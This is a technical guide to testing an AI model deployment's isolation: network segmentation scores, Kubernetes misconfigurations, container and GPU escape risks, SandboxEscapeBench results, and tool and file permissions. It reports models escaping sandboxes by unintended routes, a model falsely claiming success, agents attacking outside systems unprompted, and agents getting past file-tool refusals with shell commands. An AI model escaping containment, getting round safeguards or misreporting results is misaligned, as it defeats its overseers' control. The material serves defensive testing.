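*Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (Chen, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) defines reachability as the fraction of machines that an attacker can get to, directly or through other machines, from the ones compromised first. The calculation starts with the compromised machines, adds every machine they can reach, and repeats until there are none left to add. Starting from the orchestrator in the example, the first step adds three components, the second two and the third one, which leaves only the front end out of reach.

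One model by Chen and colleagues links two machines if the same user account can log in to both, because an intruder who steals the account's password can move between them. Firewall rules don't show these links. Chen and colleagues propose splitting such an account in two, which is a form of segmentation that leaves the network unchanged.

A third approach is to count attack paths, which are sequences of steps that end with the attacker achieving a goal. More paths give the attacker more choice, while a longer path means the attacker must succeed at more steps. The example has only one path from the front end to the secrets store, and it uses three connections.

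Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network*, proposes a single score based on the share of connected pairs. Dube treats connections as two-way, so a network of *n* machines has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If the rules let *m* of these pairs communicate, then:

- flatness *F* = *m* / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]
- segmentedness *S* = 1 − *F*

The example has 28 such pairs, and seven of them are connected, so *F* = 0.25 and *S* = 0.75. (Counting each direction separately would give 49/56, or 0.875.) *S* is the probability that two components chosen at random can't communicate directly.

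For a large network, Dube estimates *S* by sampling. A tester picks *M* pairs of machines at random, tries to connect each pair, and divides the number of successes by *M* to estimate *F*. To be 95% confident that the error is at most ε, the tester needs *M* ≥ 1.96² / (4ε²). For an error of at most 0.1, that is 97 pairs, regardless of the network's size. The method gave accurate results in simulations and on records from five company networks.

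But an error of 0.1 is large for networks like these. In the five real networks, which Dube chose because they were the most densely connected in the dataset, the share of pairs that communicated ranged from 1.7% to 10.2%. Estimates with a margin of ten percentage points could barely distinguish them. By the same formula, a margin of one point could require 9,604 pairs. The records also show only which machines communicated during a few days, and the rules probably permitted many more connections.

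Dube counts a pair as connected if any test in a fixed set succeeds. The tests in the paper's instructions are a ping and connection attempts to two common web ports and the DNS port, so they would miss a database that accepts connections only on its own port.

If none of the 97 pairs connects, the formula for the margin of error gives zero, even though the result is still uncertain. Dube instead combines the result with a prior assumption that about 1% of pairs are connected, and concludes with 95% confidence that the true share is below 1.5%. Without that assumption, the 3/*n* rule for attempts without a failure gives about 3%. In a network of 10,000 machines, even 1.5% is roughly 750,000 pairs, and one of them could lead from the code sandbox to the secrets store. Sampling can show that a network is becoming more open over time, but an owner who needs a particular connection to be blocked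 has to test it directly.

### What a single score hides

If an engineer adds one connection to the example assistant, eight of the 28 pairs are connected and *S* falls from 0.75 to 0.71. The fall is the same whether the new connection lets the package proxy report errors to the orchestrator or lets the code sandbox read the secrets store.

The two changes differ in how much they increase reachability, the number of ordered pairs of components in which the first can reach the second through a chain of connections. The connection from the proxy to the orchestrator raises this number from 17 to 31, because it creates a loop that lets an intruder in the sandbox or the proxy work back to the tool gateway. The connection from the sandbox to the secrets store raises it only to 18. But the second change is probably more dangerous, because it gives programs that no employee has read a direct route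 to the company's passwords. Neither measure accounts for how valuable a component is, so an owner also needs a list of the connections that must never exist.

Dube acknowledges that the score ignores the direction of connections, how they are arranged, and whether they form chains. A connection limited to one port counts the same as an unrestricted one. Dube also suggests using the score as a proxy for how hard lateral movement is, but results from a university's network give reason to doubt this.

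*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) examined a university and a provider of care services that had both introduced microsegmentation, in which small groups of machines that do the same job each get their own firewall rules. On the university's network of 300 machines, permitted connections fell from 90,000 to 4,045, which would correspond to a segmentedness score above 0.9.

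To study attacks on the university, Basta and colleagues used a program that builds an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take to reach various goals. They gave it the firewall rules and the results of a scan for known software flaws. The number of shortest attack paths fell from about 1.6 million to 3,455, and their average length rose from five steps to ten.

Other results in the same study were much weaker. The number of pairs of machines reachable through chains fell by only 5.6% at the university and 27.3% at the care organisation. An intruder at the university who could take over each machine along the way could therefore still get from almost any machine to almost any other. The easiest attack still took two steps after segmentation, and 265 of the 359 two-step paths remained. A combined estimate of risk, which also accounts for how serious each flaw is, improved by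 20% on average.

Basta and colleagues attribute the university's small gain in reachability to its management services. Systems for logins, backups and name lookups need to communicate with most of the network, so many chains pass through them. The example assistant would have the same problem if the company added a monitoring server that connects to all eight components, because an intruder who took over that server could try to attack every one.

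The 99% figure also depends on how Basta and colleagues modelled the network. They assumed that every machine could initially reach every other, rather than measuring which connections were possible, so a network that already had some internal firewalls would gain less. Paths multiply as connections are added, so large percentage cuts are easy to achieve. The attack graph includes only flaws that the scanner found and is based on the firewall rules as written, and no tester tried to break in. The figure comes from one network because the researchers had no scan results for the care organisation. One of the four researchers worked for ditno, a company that sells microsegmentation.

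### Faults in real configurations

All of these measures can mislead if the running system behaves differently from its written rules. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in 287 open-source Kubernetes applications published by six organisations. It assumed an intruder who controls one container and has ordinary access to the cluster's network, but no other privileges.

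Each application comes as a package of configuration files that list, among other things, the ports its containers use. The researchers used their own program to read the files, then installed the application in an empty cluster and recorded which ports were actually open. They did this twice, because some programs choose new port numbers each time they start. After each application, they deleted the cluster and built a new one. At the end, they compared the labels of all the applications, looking for clashes that would appear only if several ran in the same cluster.

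They found 634 misconfigurations, which affected 259 of the 287 applications.

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| No network policy, or one that is switched off | 241 |
| An open port that the configuration doesn't declare | 188 |
| A declared port that isn't open | 67 |
| Different components or services sharing labels | 57 |
| Port numbers that change at each start | 35 |
| A service that points to a wrong or missing port | 35 |
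| A container that uses the host's own network | 11 |

Undeclared ports are common because Kubernetes treats the declaration as documentation and doesn't enforce it. In Concourse, a program that builds and tests software, the main server's control channels to its worker machines were supposed to be available only on the server itself, but any pod in the cluster could use them. The researchers used them to run their own containers on the workers. If the example assistant's model server had an undeclared port for administrators, a policy that let the orchestrator connect to the server on any port would expose that port to the orchestrator.

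An otherwise correct network policy can fail when components share a label. If someone gave the code sandbox the same label as the tool gateway, the rule that lets the gateway connect to the secrets store would also let the sandbox connect. The developers who responded to the researchers considered shared labels the most serious of the faults, and ports that are declared but not open the least serious.

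Enabling the supplied network policies helped only partly. Bufalino and colleagues turned on any disabled policies in the 101 applications that came with them. They write that the policies failed to fix the faults in most cases, but misconfigured ports were still reachable in only 18 of these applications. Some of the failures involved containers on the host's network, where policies have no effect.

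Intruders cannot exploit every misconfiguration. Wikimedia, for example, deliberately declares only the ports that other components need and generates its network policies from those declarations, so its undeclared ports are closed to the rest of the cluster. The total of 634 excludes false alarms, which made up about 8% of the original findings. The researchers installed the applications with default or nearly default settings, some of which a careful company would change. At least 30 applications have since received fixes.

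Organisations that publish packages told the researchers that users should write their own policies, based on the traffic they observe. But organisations that use other people's packages often base those policies on the declared ports. Each side leaves part of the work to the other, which may help explain why missing policies were the most common fault.

The researchers tried 11 existing security tools on a selection of faulty configurations, and none reported the undeclared ports. Six of the tools read only configuration files, so they couldn't detect these ports. The comparison favours the researchers' own program because they defined the faults themselves, but it shows that a clean report from such a tool is weak evidence that the network is closed.

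### How often to test

Companies that handle payment cards have had to test their segmentation regularly for years. The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body, publishes the PCI DSS, a set of security rules for organisations that store, process or transmit card data. Systems properly isolated from the card data fall outside many of these rules, so companies can save money by segmenting their networks, which also gives them a reason to overstate how isolated their systems are.

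The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "adequate network segmentation" in the PCI DSS* (2014) counts a system as isolated only if an attacker who had compromised it still couldn't affect the security of the card data. Showing that the system has no direct connection to the data is therefore not enough, because an intruder might reach the data through a chain of other systems.

According to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the requirements, a company that relies on segmentation must test it at least once every 12 months and after any change to it. The test must cover every segmentation control and confirm that together they isolate the card data from all systems that the rules don't cover. Service providers, which handle card data for other companies, must test at least every six months, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test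 penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025). The tester may be an employee but must be organisationally independent. Service providers previously had to test once a year. The shorter interval took effect in February 2018, according to the Council's *How does PCI DSS Requirement 11.3.4.1 impact timing of penetration tests*.

For an AI system, the requirement to test after any change matters more than the requirement to test every year, because an owner may connect the assistant to a new tool every few weeks, and each new tool usually needs a new connection. Cloud systems also change without anyone deciding to alter the segmentation. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) lists this constant change among the difficulties of keeping segmentation effective.

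The owner can easily script the example's 49 refusal checks and repeat them whenever a component or rule changes, much as Davidovich and colleagues probe each sandbox before an agent starts. An independent tester can then focus the yearly test on what the script doesn't cover, such as connections missing from the diagram and chains that pass through shared services.

### What a passed test does not show

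Even if the network blocks all 49 connections, an attacker can still misuse the seven that it permits. For example, a customer's email could cause the tool gateway to send out a confidential document. Blocking the 49 connections also doesn't stop data from leaving inside ordinary requests to a permitted destination, or stop an intruder from taking over the destination itself, as OpenAI's agents did with their package proxy in July 2026.

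Owners can reduce this risk by making each permitted connection as narrow as possible. For example, they can let the tool gateway reach only the ports it needs on the secrets store and retrieve only the passwords it needs. A network rule can restrict the ports. The store has to restrict the passwords by checking each request, so a network test can't confirm that limit.

Segmentation that passes its tests also depends on the security of the hosts. The network plugin enforces Kubernetes network policies from outside the container, so a program confined to the container can't change them. An intruder who gains control of the host may be able to switch the policies off or use the connections of any other component on that host. If the code sandbox and the tool gateway share a host, a container escape could let an intruder in the sandbox reach the secrets store through the gateway's connection,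 even though the network blocked the sandbox's own connections to the store in every test.

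## Testing container isolation

A container escape can undo the network's restrictions, so testers also need to find out how well the example assistant's code sandbox confines the code it runs. They read the sandbox's settings, compare its installed software with lists of known flaws, and have a person or an AI model try to break out from inside.

### What separates a container from its host

A program can do very little without the kernel. To open a file, send data or start another program, it has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. A container is an ordinary program whose system calls the kernel treats more strictly. Linux has four main mechanisms for this:

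- Namespaces determine what a program can see. A program in the code sandbox has its own list of processes, files and network connections, and the host's don't appear in it.
- Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time a program can use.
- Capabilities are the separate powers that make up an administrator's authority on Linux, such as the power to load code into the kernel. A program can be the administrator inside its container and still lack most of them.
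- System-call filters refuse requests that the program has no need to make.

Many hosts also run AppArmor or SELinux, which can deny a program access to a file even if the file's own permissions allow it. The security website privsec.dev describes Linux containers as "glorified namespaces" and notes that their designers never meant them to isolate programs as strongly as virtual machines do.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the same kernel enforces the limits and handles the program's requests. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and an ordinary container can use most of them. If a flaw in one of them lets a program run its own code in the kernel, the attacker controls the limits on every container on that host. Filtering system calls and withholding capabilities reduce this risk by limiting how much kernel code the program can reach, which namespaces and cgroups mostly don't do.

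An attacker can sometimes escape a container without a flaw in the kernel. The container runtime, the program that sets up containers, runs with the host's privileges and has had flaws of its own. The owner can also make escape possible by letting a container write to the host's settings or use the interface that starts other containers.

### Stronger isolation and what it costs

Owners who want stronger isolation than a plain container provides can put a second kernel between the program and the host. Google's gVisor is one such kernel, and it runs as an ordinary program. It handles most of the sandboxed program's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel.

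A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own complete kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Amazon's Firecracker creates small virtual machines with only a few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. Each simulated device is code that an attacker might exploit, so having fewer of them leaves less code to attack.

| Isolation | What an attacker must defeat | Main costs |
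|---|---|---|
| Plain container | The host's kernel, the container runtime or a careless setting | Very low; starting one is little more than starting a process |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the host's kernel through the calls that gVisor uses | Slower system calls and file access; some programs don't work |
| Small virtual machine | Usually the virtual machine's own kernel, then the hypervisor | Memory for an extra kernel; a suitable processor; few devices |
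| Full virtual machine | The same, but with more simulated devices to attack | More memory and a slower start |

The last three rows apply only if the settings are sensible. A virtual machine gives little protection if the host shares folders with it or accepts a default password from it.

MITRE, an American research organisation, generally considers containers weaker than virtual machines, because a kernel usually exposes more to attack than a hypervisor does. It also notes that containers have less performance overhead and that designers can combine the two. But a container limited to a few system calls may expose less code than a full virtual machine with dozens of simulated devices, so an evaluator should find out what the program can reach.

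Official advice nevertheless favours the hypervisor. As Marchand and colleagues report, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that standard container software generally doesn't provide a strong security boundary on its own. The NCSC recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove network access and other privileges that the program doesn't need. According to *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022), a commentary on payment-card guidance, Microsoft also regards Windows containers as a security boundary only when a hypervisor isolates them.

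Marchand and colleagues write that the large companies that run models for customers typically use small virtual machines or gVisor, while much open-source agent software relies on plain containers because they are fast and compatible. To follow the NCSC's advice, the company in the example would run the code sandbox's container inside its own virtual machine. A program that escaped the container would then control a virtual machine with no other components on it.

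### Graphics processors

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). To use a GPU, a container needs access to the device and driver files that match the host's driver. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides both while the container starts. To do so, the toolkit runs with high privileges on the host, even though the container may hold files from an attacker. The driver also adds code to the host's kernel, and programs in the container can call that code.

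The toolkit has repeatedly had serious flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), a database entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the start-up code that let an attacker run code with elevated permissions. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Wiz, the security company that discovered it, reports that it affected every version up to 1.17.7, though versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one mode of operation.

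Another flaw followed in July 2026, with a score of 8.5 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). The software checks something and uses it a moment later, so an attacker can change it in between. A 2024 flaw in the toolkit was the same type, according to Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260216175* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed, and offers no practical remedy other than the update. An owner who installed the 2025 fix and then stopped updating was still exposed to the 2026 flaw.

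These flaws matter most where several customers share a host and each can supply containers. Wiz calls them a systemic risk for AI cloud services and says its researchers used similar container escapes to reach customers' data at Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz has a commercial interest in the warning because it sells cloud security, but the advisories support the point that such flaws recur.

The danger of the 2025 flaw to the example assistant depends on the attacker, who had to get the toolkit to start a container they had prepared. Someone who can only email the company can't do that, but someone who tampers with the supplier's model-server software might. The code sandbox probably doesn't need a GPU, so the tester should confirm that it has no access to one. If it does need one, the hypervisor can assign a GPU to the sandbox's virtual machine. A flaw in the toolkit would then expose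 only that machine, though other virtual machines generally couldn't use that GPU at the same time.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

SandboxEscapeBench, by Marchand and colleagues, tests whether a model can escape a container. Each container runs inside a virtual machine, which acts as the host and holds the file that the model must read. If the model escapes the container, the virtual machine still separates it from the computer running the experiment.

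The 18 tasks cover three layers of software. Four concern Kubernetes, eight concern the container runtime and its settings, and six concern the kernel. (The paper calls the Kubernetes layer "orchestration", which has nothing to do with the orchestrator in the example assistant.)

In eight of the tasks, the escape depends on how somebody configured the container, for instance by giving it too many privileges or access to the host's folders. Each of the other ten depends on a publicly documented flaw that the owner hasn't patched. The identifiers of these flaws date from 2016 to 2024.

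A security expert rated each task for difficulty from 1 to 5. Level 1 tasks are obvious misconfigurations that a professional could exploit in less than ten minutes, while level 5 tasks require one to two hours and a deep understanding of the system. Three tasks are at level 1, three at level 2, seven at level 3, two at level 4 and three at level 5. Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and their ratings often differed from the first expert's by one level but never by more than two.

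For most tasks, the model has administrator rights inside the container. It also has a network connection to the host and the internet, but no search tool. The prompt describes the work as an authorised security exercise and doesn't reveal the weakness. To succeed, the model must submit the exact text of the file. The researchers confirmed that each task was solvable by giving the model a working solution in separate runs.

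### What the models achieved

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, planning five runs per task, or 90 runs per model. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its runs and GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. The two leading models solved every task at levels 1 and 2 every time.

The researchers write that neither model succeeded at level 4 or 5, but their full results table shows that Opus 4.5 succeeded in two of five runs on one level-5 task. They don't explain the discrepancy. They had earlier caught Opus 4.5 exploiting an easier flaw than the intended one on this task, so it may have done something similar in these two runs.

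UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which announced the benchmark, also described the hardest tasks as unsolved. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) went further, reporting on 30 March that models had not solved the kernel-level tasks. That was wrong even for the first group of models, because the paper's table shows that GPT-5 escaped in all five runs of a level-3 task based on a kernel flaw.

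Both accounts were soon out of date. The researchers tested four newer models, and one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, solved every task at least once and succeeded in 76 of its 90 runs (84%).

In describing the progress, the paper compares two different measures. It gives Opus 4.5's result as 56% of samples and says that Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on 100% of samples. The 56% doesn't match Opus 4.5's rate per run, but it does match the number of tasks that it solved at least once, which was 10 out of 18. On that measure, the rise was from 56% to 100%. Measured by runs, it was from 49% to 84%. (The full table leaves out six of Opus 4.5's runs, which raises its rate to 52%.)

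The next table separates the configuration tasks from the tasks based on known flaws, using the runs that the paper's full table counts.

| Model | Tokens per run | Successful runs, configuration tasks | Successful runs, known flaws | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 39 of 40 | 5 of 49 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 38 of 38 | 6 of 46 | 10 of 18 |
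| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 40 of 40 | 19 of 50 | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 37 of 37 | 22 of 50 | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 36 of 40 | 22 of 50 | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 39 of 40 | 37 of 50 | 18 of 18 |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 already exploited a badly configured container almost every time, so nearly all the later progress was in exploiting known, unpatched flaws. Owners who leave a container misconfigured should expect a capable model to find the problem. The limited skill of earlier models gave some protection to owners who were slow to install updates, but they had much less once Mythos Preview existed.

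Part of the improvement may come from the token budget, which was 40 times larger for the newer models. For the first models, each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. That trend is an average over many different weaknesses, so it can't show how Opus 4.5 would have done with 100 million tokens, a budget nobody reports having given it.

Comparisons with other organisations' tests also need care. The research group Epoch AI points out that Mythos Preview has two versions, and that some published results come from an early version with cyber abilities close to GPT-5.5's. The April version was much stronger.

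The difficulty ratings were a poor predictor of how often models succeeded. Mythos Preview succeeded in 13 of 15 runs at level 5 but only 3 of 10 at level 4. The other three new models never succeeded at level 4, yet each solved at least two of the three level-5 tasks. There are only two level-4 tasks, both in the Kubernetes layer, so the low success rate at that level may be due to those particular tasks. Even so, a model that fails to exploit a level-4 weakness may still exploit one that experts rate as harder.

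### Why runs failed

Some models failed because they stopped early. GPT-5.2 stopped before using all its tokens in 92.3% of its failed runs, often after stating that the task was impossible or asking for proof of authorisation. Opus 4.5 continued until its tokens ran out. Stopping early may help explain why GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of runs, far fewer than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but they can't check this without knowing how OpenAI trained it.

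A model that refuses or gives up early is a poor test of a container, because a real attacker could reword the request or use another model. Before taking a low score as evidence that the container is secure, the tester should read the transcripts to check whether the model was still attempting to escape when the run ended.

Other models claimed success when they had failed. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 86.7% of the failed runs that the researchers checked for false claims, and it submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per run. Comparing each answer with the exact text of the file showed whether the model had escaped. A tester who relied on the model's own account would have reported many escapes that never happened.

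In a separate experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for. The hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks, which suggests that its difficulty was often in finding the weakness rather than exploiting it. The hint helped GPT-5 reach solutions sooner when it had few tokens, but barely changed its final results. A tester can similarly tell the model which software versions the sandbox runs, since an intruder might already know them.

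In the longer runs, the newer models also sometimes failed because an attempted escape crashed the container or the virtual machine and they could not continue. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, 20 of Opus 4.6's 31, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. Mythos Preview's 84% success rate may therefore understate what it could do with a fresh environment after each crash.

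Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in a real system, it would attract attention and end the attack. That is reasonable if somebody investigates the crash. Otherwise, the attacker may get another attempt, because Kubernetes restarts crashed containers automatically.

A crash can also do damage even when the escape fails. Of 75 crashes the researchers identified in the longer runs, 18 made the whole virtual machine unresponsive. If the code sandbox shared a host with the tool gateway, such a crash could stop the gateway too. A tester should therefore record crashes separately from other failures and note what else stopped working.

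### Routes that nobody planned

In two of the four unintended escape routes in the benchmark, the model connected over the network from the container to the virtual machine and logged in with credentials that came with the virtual-machine software, without exploiting any flaw in the container. One route used a standard password, and the other used a key that is publicly available online and whose location the model recalled.

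The other two routes were in tasks that each ran an old kernel chosen for a particular flaw. In both, the model used another known flaw in the same kernel, which it found easier to exploit. The researchers turned off password logins, replaced the public key, and removed the features and privileges that these two routes relied on.

The first two routes expose a gap in the example's network tests. All 49 connections that the network should refuse are between components, and none is from a component to its own host. A tester in the code sandbox should also try to reach the host's login service and any other program listening on the host. The other two routes are a reason to update an old kernel fully, because a model may use another hole if the owner closes only the one that the tester reported.

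### What zero escapes can show

Suppose a model makes five attempts to leave the code sandbox and all of them fail. The result is less reassuring than it sounds. Marchand and colleagues use the Wilson score interval, a standard way to estimate the range of true success rates compatible with a set of results. With no successes in *n* runs, the 95% interval starts at zero and its upper end is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96.

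For five runs, this is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43%. More runs narrow the range.

| Runs without an escape | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 380 | 1.0% |

The 3/*n* rule gives a slightly lower 3% for 100 runs because it sets only an upper limit, whereas the Wilson interval also sets a lower one. The rule is an approximation for larger numbers of runs and works badly for five, where it would give 60%.

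On one of the benchmark's level-4 tasks, Mythos Preview escaped in one run out of five, while Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 never did. However, a model with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of never escaping in five runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The results therefore don't establish that Mythos Preview was the only one of the four able to solve the task.

Pooling runs from different tasks gives a narrower interval, but that interval is for average success across the tasks. For example, a model that fails all ten runs on the two level 4 tasks has an interval of 0% to 28% for its average success on them, but it could still be considerably better at one than the other.

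Even a low escape rate may be too high if the attacker can keep trying. At 3.7% per attempt, the chance of at least one escape in 100 independent attempts is about 98%. Cost won't necessarily stop the attacker, because many of the runs with 2.5 million tokens cost around one dollar each. An owner who relies on a low escape rate should also limit the number of attempts, for example by shutting down the sandbox and alerting somebody after suspicious behaviour.

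The interval also applies only to the model, prompt, token budget and container tested. Marchand and colleagues warn against concluding that a weakness is absent because a model didn't exploit it within a certain budget.

### From the benchmark to a real sandbox

Mythos Preview's 84% success rate comes from tests in which every container had a planted weakness and nobody was watching, so it doesn't mean that the model could escape 84% of containers in actual use. The researchers say that the results don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed against a defended system.

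In other respects, the benchmark may understate an attacker's abilities. The agents were simple, with no web search or long-term memory. Every published task uses a known type of weakness, so success on them is weak evidence of how often a model would discover a new type. UK AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations. The benchmark also excludes attacks on the hypervisor and on hardware, such as side channels, which reveal secrets through timing or other physical effects. The results support the NCSC's advice by showing how containers fail, but they don't test how well a hypervisor would resist attack.

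The prompt told the models to escape, so the results don't show how often a model would try without being told. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in later UK AISI tests, models that hadn't been prompted to cheat sometimes attacked systems outside the target, including the one hosting them. But Anthropic says Claude didn't deliberately try to escape its test environment in any of the incidents the company disclosed in 2026.

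The published benchmark results stop at GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, so they don't cover newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident and announced only on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

An evaluator can test the example's code sandbox using the benchmark's method, but needs at least two copies of the sandbox. The first has exactly the same settings and software versions as the real one. The second is identical to the first except for one planted weakness, such as an unnecessary privilege. Each copy runs in a separate virtual machine, disconnected from the company's network, with a marked file outside the container. The evaluator gives the same model the same prompt and token budget in both.

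If the model escapes from the second copy but not from the first, its failure on the first is some evidence that the first is secure, because the model tried to exploit at least one weakness in that environment and succeeded. If it escapes from neither, the test provides little evidence about the sandbox, and the evaluator needs a stronger attacker. Several copies with different weaknesses give a better idea of what the model can find, because a model that exploits a careless setting may still miss an unpatched kernel flaw.

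An evaluator who runs this test still needs to review the settings. Anyone who reads the container's configuration and permissions can see all eight configuration weaknesses in the benchmark, and checking version numbers against published advisories would reveal the known flaws. Both checks cost less than hundreds of model runs, and the evaluator can repeat them after every change. The runs are more useful for finding what the review missed, such as a default password on the host.

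The test record should list the versions of the kernel, the container runtime and any GPU toolkit, along with the model, its token budget and the number of runs. The owner should repeat the test when any of that software changes, or when there is a much stronger model, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

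## Testing the boundaries around tools, files and credentials

The example assistant can do harm even if its container and network pass every test, because it does most of its work through access it was deliberately given. For example, the tool gateway can email a confidential document over a permitted connection, using a valid password.

A tester finds out whose rights each tool call uses and whether each permission ends with the task it was granted for. The tester also examines whether anything can change between a check and the action that relies on it, and whether a trusted program later acts on a file that the agent wrote.

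### How an agent reaches its tools

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 so that developers wouldn't have to write a separate connection for every combination of model and tool. An MCP server sends the orchestrator a list of its tools, with each tool's description and the arguments it accepts, and the orchestrator includes this list in the model's input. When the model outputs a tool call, the orchestrator sends it to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The tool gateway in the example could be an MCP server.

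An MCP server often holds its own credentials, such as the password to the company's mail account. The protocol standardises the messages, but the server still has to check whether the employee behind a call is allowed to take the requested action. Tool descriptions are another risk, because the model reads them and their author can hide instructions there. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites Hasan and colleagues, who examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found this kind of tampering, known as tool poisoning, in 5.5% and conventional security flaws in 7.2%.

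### Whose rights a call carries

The gateway becomes a confused deputy if it logs in to the ticket service with an account that can change every ticket and doesn't check which employee is asking. The tester can submit forbidden calls by hand to see whether the gateway refuses them. To learn whether anything else would stop a call that the gateway let through by mistake, the tester submits a permitted call and reads the ticket service's own log. If the log names the employee, the ticket service can apply that employee's limits itself. If the log names a shared account, the gateway's check is probably the only protection, and the developers must get it right for every tool they add.

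Searches need a separate test because the orchestrator queries the document index directly, without going through the gateway. The tester adds a marked document that only the finance department may read, then uses a support employee's account to ask about its subject. The system fails the test if the marked text appears anywhere in the model's input, even if the model leaves it out of the answer, because a differently worded question might lead the model to reveal it.

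Some calls are not triggered by an employee's request, such as those the assistant makes when it summarises complaints every night. The owner has to decide whose access rights that job uses, or it may run with all of the gateway's rights.

Checking the employee's permissions doesn't stop a customer's email from influencing a tool call that the employee is allowed to make. Rashidi describes SEAgent, a system that treats such cases as a confused-deputy problem and tracks how information moves between agents and tools. With similar tracking, the gateway in the example could refuse to email a confidential document once a customer's text had entered the model's input.

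### Agents with all of a user's rights

A coding agent on an employee's own computer usually runs with all of that employee's permissions, so no separate service limits what it does to the employee's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 13 orchestrators, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. 158 reports describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing any harm.

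The researchers looked for causes in the model, the orchestrator and the user, and many reports had more than one.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Orchestrator** | **218** |
| Rules for the built-in file tools didn't cover the command line | 77 |
| A filter judged a command by its text instead of its effect | 52 |
| A sandbox blocked legitimate work or left important files exposed | 41 |
| **Model** | **168** |
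| It took a wrong action | 130 |
| It didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| It obeyed a prompt injection | 21 |
| **User** | **105** |
| The user had switched on automatic approval | 80 |
| The approval request didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

Prompt injection contributed to only 21 reports, so a tester who tried only hostile text would probably have missed most of these failures. In several reports, the orchestrator refused to open a file with its own file-reading tool, and the agent then read the same file with an ordinary command. A tester can check for this kind of fault, the most common of those listed for orchestrators, by picking a forbidden result, such as reading a password file, and trying to achieve it with every tool the agent has.

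The counts don't show how often agents cause harm, because people rarely report uneventful sessions and popular products attract more reports. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, although the researchers reviewed its work.

Many orchestrators restrict the command line with a denylist, a list of forbidden commands. Unlike an allowlist, it lets through anything its author didn't think of. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 denylists from public software projects. Their program, ShellSieve, works out which file operations each list is meant to block, such as reading or deleting certain files. It then prompts a language model for other commands with the same effect, runs each one in a sandbox, and counts it only if the file was actually read, deleted or otherwise affected.

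Nearly all the lists had gaps for some operations. For each of seven kinds of operation, Chen and Lin looked at the lists that blocked at least one way of doing it. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of those lists left another way open. A list would need an average of 217 more commands to block every way ShellSieve found to read a file.

People writing the lists tended to miss less familiar commands and those with several uses, perhaps because they needed the latter for legitimate work. The gaps weren't especially obscure, since the short public documentation for most of the missed commands mentions the operation in question. Even the built-in list for one of Claude Code's modes left out a standard program that can run arbitrary code.

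A gap in a denylist doesn't mean an attack will succeed, because a command on neither the denylist nor the allowlist usually still needs approval from the user or another model. Chen and Lin consider this a weak safeguard and cite a figure from Anthropic that users approve 93% of requests. But careful users would also approve most requests if most were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. The researchers also had to infer from each list what its author intended, so they may have counted some deliberate omissions as gaps. They may also have missed some gaps, because ShellSieve can't find every alternative command and didn't test network access.

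The example's tool gateway avoids much of this problem by offering a few fixed actions, such as sending an email, instead of a command line. The code sandbox has to run whatever program the model writes, so a list of forbidden commands would confine it poorly. Its limits have to come from the container, the network and the files it can reach.

### Permissions that outlast the task

An agent may need a permission for only a few minutes. For example, a coding agent changing one file might find that it also has to edit a second, and the user might allow it. Unless something withdraws that permission, the agent can still edit the second file hours later, perhaps after reading a hostile web page. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system built to prevent this.

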